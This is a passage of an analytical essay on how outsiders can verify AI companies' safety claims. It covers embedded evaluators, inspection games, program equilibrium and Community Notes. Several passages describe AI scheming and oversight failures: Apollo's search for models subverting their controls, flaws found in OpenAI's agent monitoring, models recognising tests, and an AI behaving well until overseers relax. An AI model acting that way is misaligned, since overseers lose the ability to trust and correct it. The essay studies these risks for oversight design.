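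| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

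Apollo and OpenAI specified these claims in advance, which helps, but some are harder to verify than others. Apollo can test the last claim by planting examples and counting how many the monitors catch. It can check the third by searching records of what models did, if the records are complete. Auditors are poor at establishing claims like the second, because a test that provokes nothing may have been the wrong test.

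Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If it found nothing and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. That is much better than silence because readers would know that something was missing, as Milgrom's argument about disclosure requires.

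Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has six weeks from early December to examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The pilot covers only released models, which is a serious limitation. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, so the public may learn nothing about the systems that pose the newest risks. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, which gives directors better evidence but does little to inform regulators or rivals. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

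METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, is an interpretability company. Its researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models during training to monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This could be valuable because examining a model at successive stages may show when an unwanted tendency appeared, which is hard to learn from the finished model. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks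 much like contract work, and it does seem closer to engineering help than to an audit, since Goodfire is not primarily testing a stated claim for people outside the company.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She added that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff and sets different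 terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests, but most of the terms the article criticises are on record elsewhere.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally and can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims at issue.

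This defence has some merit. An auditor testing one claim about one training run may not need all of Slack, and wider access would expose more secrets for little gain. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. Narrow access also works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask. An unplanned conversation is one of the few ways an outsider can hear about a problem missing from the agreed list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet the pledge, which seems fair.

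In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them linked the dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, while the company cited its rules on sensitive information. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was first author of the paper that called readable chains of thought a fragile opportunity, and had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He later called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio. Both explanations for the dismissals could be partly true, because an employee who helps an evaluator may also break a confidentiality rule, or appear to. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors, and an auditor cannot easily measure how much they leave out.

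### What the public has learned so far

Transluce's pilot will run into January 2027 and Apollo's for longer, so the published evidence comes from other work by METR. The most informative example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which assesses how much AI is speeding up the development of AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, but the access was similarly deep.

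Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

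The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes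 of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

A companion paper shows more directly what an auditor can add. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but readers could easily have taken it to mean well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic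 that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment led many readers to expect faster progress, though he had largely expected the result himself. Those readers could not see the evidence, so they must have relied heavily on METR's reputation. Part of that reputation comes from its willingness to disagree with the companies it studies. In May, for example, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The November result also went further than Anthropic's public statement, so it did not look like a favour to the company, although a company preparing to sell shares may welcome a reputation for fast progress.

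*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, describes an earlier pilot that examined how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked on site and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received 61 pages, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that the monitoring was flawed in July, but they have to rely on OpenAI's word that it has since improved.

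Such an audit might serve the rival in the opening case better than these examples suggest. The rival only needs to know whether the company kept to the computing limit, and an auditor could publish a yes or no answer even if the company redacted every figure behind it. Redaction does more damage when the question is open-ended and readers have to judge how well the evidence supports the answer.

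### Money and access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators that include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it. METR comes close to meeting them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

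Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator, is a harder case. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture may well report honestly, since it has other clients and a reputation to protect, but a suspicious rival would have little reason to count on that.

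An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs its permission to enter. Reuters reports that after the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings. But they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This suggests that access can influence an auditor much as a fee can. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

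Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal power. A bank cannot choose them or ask them to leave, while Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and agree to the terms voluntarily. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed in September, commits them to independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

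### Licensed private verifiers

One proposal would give private auditors some of that legal backing. In a 2023 paper on regulatory markets, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to regulate AI in detail. They propose that governments choose the outcomes they want and license private firms to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, and the firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the firms and could withdraw their licences. Fathom, a US nonprofit, promotes a related plan for independent verification organisations. A developer that passed would gain some protection in lawsuits, which would give developers a reason to seek an audit even if no law required one.

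Keller Scholl compares such verifiers with credit-rating agencies, which were also officially recognized private firms and took fees from the companies whose debts they rated. The comparison reveals a real weakness, because competition among verifiers can reward leniency. Suppose a strict verifier rejects 30 of every 100 applicants and a lenient one rejects five. If both certificates give the same legal protection, a developer with doubts about its model will go to the lenient verifier, and the strict one will lose business until it relaxes its standards.

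Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would notice bad results and revoke the licence. This would work much better for frequent, visible errors than for hidden aims, as would the licences that Konrad and colleagues propose. Even though bonds default often enough to provide a record, regulators did not correct the rating agencies before 2008. A government could reduce the problem by testing the verifiers, for example by giving them models with planted faults and publishing how many they found. It could also assign verifiers to companies and pay them from a common levy, so that leniency would not bring them extra customers.

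California and Illinois both included audit rules in AI laws of 2026. A law can stop a company from refusing an audit, which the Accord cannot do, but this makes the audit little more independent if the company still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides what the auditor may see. A legislature could also give auditors the right to question any employee and forbid retaliation against those who answer. Staff would have more reason to trust that legal protection than their employer's assurance.

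## Whether verified claims lead to cooperation

The regulator in the opening case only has to decide whether to approve a model, so a reliable audit could be enough. The rival company has a harder choice because it may do better by breaking the computing limit, even if an auditor convinces it that its competitor is complying. Whether believable claims lead to cooperation therefore depends on how much each side would gain by cheating and what both sides must give up to detect cheating.

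### A game of inspection

Suppose two developers have agreed to a limit, and each can restrain itself or race ahead. The table gives each developer's payoff, with the row developer's first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without inspection, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't race, racing yields 5 instead of 3, and if the rival does, it yields 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

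Now suppose that inspectors detect a breach with probability q, early enough for the other developer to start racing too. A cheat whom they catch gets 1 and a cheat whom they miss gets 5, so cheating is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

on average. Restraint holds if this is at most 3, which means that q must be at least 0.5. An inspection that misses nearly half of all breaches can still be good enough.

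The required detection rate, q, rises with the gain from cheating. If racing alone were worth 21 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch 90% of breaches. That gain could be large in AI because a developer might expect a lasting advantage from being first to build a much more capable system.

Inspection also exposes secrets. If this lowers each developer's payoff by k, mutual restraint yields 3 − k. Neither developer will accept inspection unless that is at least 1, the payoff from an open race, so k can be at most 2. Let x be the intrusiveness of the inspection, from 0 to 1, and suppose that q = x. The next table compares a case in which the loss grows quickly with intrusiveness (k = 5x) with one in which it grows more slowly (k = 3x).

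| Intrusiveness x | Does inspection deter cheating? | Value of restraint if k = 5x | Value of restraint if k = 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 2/3 | Yes | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | Yes | −1.0 | 0.6 |

An agreement needs a "yes" and a value of at least 1. No level of inspection meets both conditions when k = 5x, but any level from 0.5 to about 0.67 does when k = 3x. The threshold is k = 4x, so a design that exposes fewer secrets for the same chance of detection can make an agreement possible even if the developers don't trust each other any more.

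The game is highly simplified. The developers are identical and choose only once, and a developer caught cheating loses only its head start. Adding a fine of 2 would lower the required q to 1/3. False alarms would raise it. If each developer had a 10% chance of being falsely accused, and any accusation set off a race, mutual restraint would be worth only 2.62 before inspection costs, and q would have to be about 0.6.

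The other side must also respond when it learns of a breach. NIPP (2026), a US security think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If inspectors caught 80% of breaches but the other side acted on only 60% of those, the effective q would be 0.48, just too low to sustain cooperation.

Even a good inspection does not guarantee restraint. When q is 0.6, a developer that expects its rival to restrain does better by restraining (3 against 2.6, before inspection costs). But if it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing from the start (1 against 0.6, assuming it detects the rival's breach equally often). With inspection, cheating is no longer always the better choice. Each developer will restrain if it expects the other to, but something other than inspection has to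 create that expectation.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a similar trade-off to explain why states have seldom agreed to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and two states should usually be able to find an agreement that leaves both better off. A state could remove the other's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would also learn how to attack them.

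Monitoring must therefore reveal enough for the other side to detect cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. In Coe and Vaynman's main model only one side can arm, but they show in an online appendix that the main results still hold if both can, as two AI developers could.

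One result is that an agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitoring state would see any breach at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by trying one. But the proof assumes that monitoring can be made as accurate as necessary. Inspectors might come close to this when counting missiles or chips, but auditors looking for a hidden aim cannot.

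Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it obstructed inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. He had reason to fear the visits, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while helping his domestic opponents. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

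Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were.

In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. The 1987 treaty avoided the problem partly by using a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

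These cases support the theory fairly well because the same governments accepted some limits and rejected others, broadly as the theory predicts. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. The arms races they cover account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this does not mean that fear of inspection caused 40% of the failures.

Auditable AI could work like the sensor in the missile factory. A developer could keep records that let an auditor confirm the total computing power used in training without seeing the training method, and attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could further limit what the audit reveals. These measures would lower k for a given q in the inspection game. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a trusted third party as the monitor, provided that neither side's spies can penetrate it.

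A data centre, like a battleship, is large and slow to build. But the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, just as factories between the world wars could make bombers or airliners. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, which makes states reluctant to limit it. An outsider could perhaps estimate a company's total computing capacity without its help, but would need its cooperation to learn what the chips were doing. An audit for a hidden aim needs much deeper access, so k is high, and still misses many cases, so q is low.

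### Programs that read each other

States cannot prove what they intend to do. Because a computer program's code determines what it will do, researchers have studied the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. Moshe Tennenholtz named it "program equilibrium" in 2004.

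In this version of the game, each developer submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. The simplest successful program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both developers submit this program, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the developer that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is stable even though the developers meet only once and nobody can punish them afterwards.

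This arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect against it. Two companies that wrote the same policy in different programming languages would end up racing.

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what another program does, however its author wrote it. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If those axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot. It is harder to see what two FairBots will do, because each needs a proof about the other. They in fact cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true",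 then it can prove the statement. In outline:

1. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If that statement had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

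*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this argument to show that two FairBots form an equilibrium. A program that defects against FairBot gains nothing, because FairBot will not find a proof that the program cooperates and will defect too.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, since such a program would not retaliate if FairBot defected. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, so programs that can read each other's code will not necessarily be kind to one another.

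Searching for proofs can take an enormous amount of computation, and Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are often very inefficient. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if each runs the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, as described in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. If that probability is 5%, two such programs running each other finish after 20 steps on average and always cooperate. Against such a program, one that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes programs of this kind as more practical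 than those that search for proofs.

### Paying to look inside

Running another party's program may take a lot of resources, and often only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If the system is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Alice loses all her savings and Bobble takes $150,000. Without further information, she refuses.

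Bobble then shares enough of the code for Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in isolation and see what it will do. In one equilibrium, Alice pays for this check five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than when she refuses.

If the check costs $1,000, Bobble cheats 1% of the time, but Alice still checks five times in six. She has to check that often to remove Bobble's average gain from cheating, and Bobble's payoffs do not depend on what she pays the programmer. A lower price therefore reduces cheating without making Alice check more often. If the check costs more than $20,000, this equilibrium disappears. At any positive price there is also an equilibrium in which Alice expects Bobble to cheat and refuses without checking. As in the inspection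 game, being able to check does not make Alice expect enough cooperation for a check to be worth its price.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation can help both sides whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated party. But they assume that the simulation predicts exactly what that party will do. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, find that simulation may no longer help both sides if the simulated party can make random choices that the simulating party cannot predict. It can still help in some cases, for example if the simulating party can choose how much to entrust, as Alice could by handing over $5,000 to start.

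### Disclosure with conditions attached

A party might be willing to reveal a secret if it knew the other party would not misuse the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first is unsure whether the second's army is strong, so it may offer the second too little. The second could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

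Suppose the first country gains 2 from a surprise attack that hits the weak point and loses 3 from one that hits the wrong place. Without inspection, an attack has an expected value of −0.5, so the country does not attack. After inspection reveals the weak point, an attack is worth 2. A strong country may therefore keep inspectors out and fight a war that proof of its strength would have prevented. This is a small example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. It is also an exception to Grossman and Milgrom's argument that sellers with good news will disclose it.

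DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment device that reads the other side's device before revealing anything. It discloses its country's strength only if the other device is committed to disclosing in return and to carrying out the agreed settlement, which rules out the attack. Otherwise it discloses nothing and takes the action that punishes the other side most. They prove that such devices can support any outcome the parties could reach together, provided each party gets at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. This includes outcomes in which no party could do better without another doing worse.

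They also describe a way to build the devices for AI agents. Each agent puts a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on anything outside. The copies report only the actions and disclosures that the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an ideal standard and accept that neither human institutions nor AI systems are transparent enough to meet it. One obstacle is showing that the code an agent has shared is the code that controls it. Attestation might partly solve this problem.

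### What human readers could do instead

These results assume that a machine can read another machine's code and make its own decision depend on what it finds. Human auditors could do some of this work by comparing fingerprints, as in attestation, to confirm that two companies were running identical programs. The companies could then leave a narrow decision, such as when to release more computing power for training, to a short program that both had read. That would make even the fragile rule about identical code usable, because neither company would have reason to write its own version.

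FairBot has no practical counterpart for the AI systems that companies now sell, because it needs a proof of what another program will do. Nobody can produce such a proof for a large neural network in open-ended use, even with every weight available. Simulation requires less understanding, since Alice's programmer only has to run the system and watch. As Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge, however, simulation works only if the system cannot tell that it is being simulated, and some models already recognise tests.

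A human auditor could replace the secure box and report only whether each side has met its conditions. The auditor would be slower, which matters because q counts only the breaches that inspectors detect in time.

### Trust as checking less often

Real partners usually deal with each other many times and stop checking everything once they have had good experiences. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in monitoring. An outsider can then measure trust by counting how often partners check on each other, without knowing what they think.

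In their computer model, 100 agents play repeated games that last 50 rounds on average, and agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, and in much of the analysis an agent must pay 0.25 to learn whether its partner cooperated. Some agents always cooperate and some always defect. Others play tit-for-tat, which means paying to check every round and copying the partner's last move. Perret and colleagues add two strategies to these:

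- A trusting agent checks every round until its partner has built up a lead of three cooperative moves over defections. After that it checks only a quarter of the time. If it ever catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.
- An exploiter cooperates until the other agent begins to trust it, then defects every time.

Trust raises payoffs between honest partners. Two tit-for-tat players each receive 0.75 per round, compared with about 0.94 for two trusting agents once they trust each other. But trust also lets an exploiter defect an average of about four times before the trusting agent catches it.

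In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common when monitoring had an intermediate cost, and adding the two strategies raised cooperation at every cost that Perret and colleagues tried. In games where agents want to cooperate if others do, the two strategies made little difference to cooperation unless agents sometimes defected by mistake. Trust was then useful because a tit-for-tat player punishes every mistaken defection, which can start a long series of retaliations, while a trusting agent often does not notice it.

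Lowering the checking rate from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the easier games but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, likely because an exploiter could then defect about 21 times in a 50-round game before being caught. For AI developers, this suggests inspecting intensively at first and then at random, but keeping the random checks fairly frequent if the temptation to race is strong.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its overseers relax. The comparison is apt, but their model may understate the danger of such a system. Their exploiter gains a little in each round and suffers once the other agent catches it, whereas an AI system with a hidden aim might need only one unmonitored round to do something irreversible. A few companies or governments may also behave quite differently from 100 agents that imitate their more successful peers.

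### How transparency can do harm

A developer that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Suppose one developer in the inspection game submits a program that will race unless its rival pays 1.9. The rival can read the program and see that the threat is real. Paying leaves the rival with 1.1 of its 3, slightly more than the 1 it would get from a race, so it pays, and the threatening developer ends up with 4.9. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers lopsided outcomes like this one as well as fair ones.

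Being able to read another party can even hurt the reader. Kovařík and colleagues give a game with these payoffs, with the reader's payoff listed first.

| | Other party plays left | Other party plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither can read the other, the other party plays left, because left is better for it whatever the reader does. The reader therefore plays down and gets 2. If the reader can see the other party's choice in advance, the other party can commit to playing right. The reader's best response is then up, which gives the reader only 1 and the other party 2.

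Both sides can also lose when one can simulate the other. In another of their examples, two partners could start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect the profits with a password. If the other partner can simulate her, he can work out the password and steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, because their cooperation depended on the password staying secret.

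These examples are a good reason to limit what each party can read, but not to keep everything secret. An auditor who answers one agreed question, such as whether a company kept to the limit, gives the company's rival no password and no general ability to predict the company's behaviour. Transparency can also remove bad outcomes. Kovařík and colleagues note that if a subsidy makes the cost of simulation negative, simulation eliminates the inferior equilibria in games where each side wants to cooperate if the other does. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on the situation.

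People outside an agreement may have more to fear from it than its members do. The inspection game describes two firms fixing prices just as well as two developers observing a safety limit. Each firm gets 3 if both keep prices high, 1 in a price war, and 5 if it secretly undercuts the other. Inspection that catches half of the price cuts would make the cartel stable, and customers would keep paying high prices. Coe and Vaynman titled an earlier paper on nuclear arms *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, while its other members promise never to acquire the weapons.

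A competition authority can reduce this danger if it sees the agreement and the auditors check only the published safety terms. It cannot remove the danger, because a genuine limit on computing power may also reduce the supply of AI services and raise their price. The authority would have to judge whether the added safety justified these effects. If AI agents could read one another but people could not read them, policing would be harder and human audits more necessary, because the agents might keep agreements that no outsider knew about.

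### Disputes over who gets what

Many agreements fail even when nobody doubts the facts. Suppose one developer is ahead, so that an open race would give it 3.5 and its rival 0.5, while mutual restraint would give each of them 3. Restraint would raise the total from 4 to 6, but the leader would lose 0.5. The rival would have to pay the leader at least that much, and could pay up to 2.5 without ending up worse off than in the race. Perfect inspection would let each side check whether the other had kept an agreement, but they would still have to agree on the payment.

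*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar point about states. Both sides must be open to an agreement before enforcement becomes a concern, and each wants the best terms for itself. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), states have negotiated for disarmament and stability, but also for advantage. Coe and Vaynman report that its author, John Maurer, emphasises how the United States favoured limits on the kinds of arms in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

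Domestic politics can matter as much as the quality of inspection. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

Coe and Vaynman would reply that a dispute over how to divide the gains should not prevent an agreement that leaves both sides better off. In their model, whether an agreement is possible depends on whether there is something to gain, however the parties divide it. Even a state that wants superiority should prefer to spend less to get it. This reply is fair if the parties can compensate each other and agree on how a race would turn out. AI developers may be unable to do either, because antitrust law could prevent one company from paying another to hold back, and each may believe that it would win.

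An audit could help with the disagreement over who would win. If both companies let an auditor measure how capable their unreleased models were, the company that was behind might accept less favourable terms. But that company might also learn how far it had to go to catch up, so the leader would have to decide whether the audit was worth revealing the size of its lead.

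## Attempts to coordinate around shared inspection

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a working system that people who distrust one another can all inspect. It adds a short correction to a misleading post if users with different viewpoints find the correction helpful. X publishes the program that makes this decision and the ratings it uses. Current proposals for AI companies and governments are harder to carry out because outsiders would have to inspect secret models and data centres.

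### Community Notes

Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply averaged the ratings, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. Its basic published model instead predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the generosity of rater u, f_u is that rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the slant of note n. The note's score is i_n, the part of its ratings that generosity and viewpoint do not explain. The program infers all these numbers from the ratings, without being told anyone's politics, by finding the values that fit best. It penalises large values, especially large scores, more than large slants, so it attributes agreement to a shared viewpoint where it can. In the basic model, a note appears if its score reaches 0.40. X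 has since added more models and checks.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If we ignore the penalties, two notes might have the following results.

| | Helpful votes, viewpoint +1 | Helpful votes, viewpoint −1 | Overall approval | Slant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

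Note A is more popular, but the model explains its popularity by the number of sympathetic raters. X would show only Note B.

Anyone can download the notes and ratings from X's Community Notes, run the program that scores them and compare the results with the notes on display. If X secretly raised the score of a note that the company's owner liked, the results would differ. But outsiders can't tell from the files whether X left out some ratings or whether one person controls a hundred of the accounts.

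The notes change behaviour. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most reposting happens before the note arrives. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (Yang Gao, Zhang and Rui, 2025) compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for being made public with posts whose notes fell just short. Users were about 32% more likely to delete their post if its note was public. The comparison is good evidence because the two groups of posts should otherwise be much alike. Outsiders could make it because X publishes its scores.

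*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) describes a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans. People on both the left and the right trusted a note that explained the error more than a bare warning label. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the explanation rather than to greater trust in volunteers.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the algorithm being open. To do that, researchers could show two groups the same notes and tell only one group that anyone can rerun the scoring. Few readers will ever rerun it, so any effect on their trust would depend on them believing that someone else does. One clear result of openness is that Meta used X's published algorithm as the starting point for its own notes in 2025.

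### A shared ceiling for AI companies

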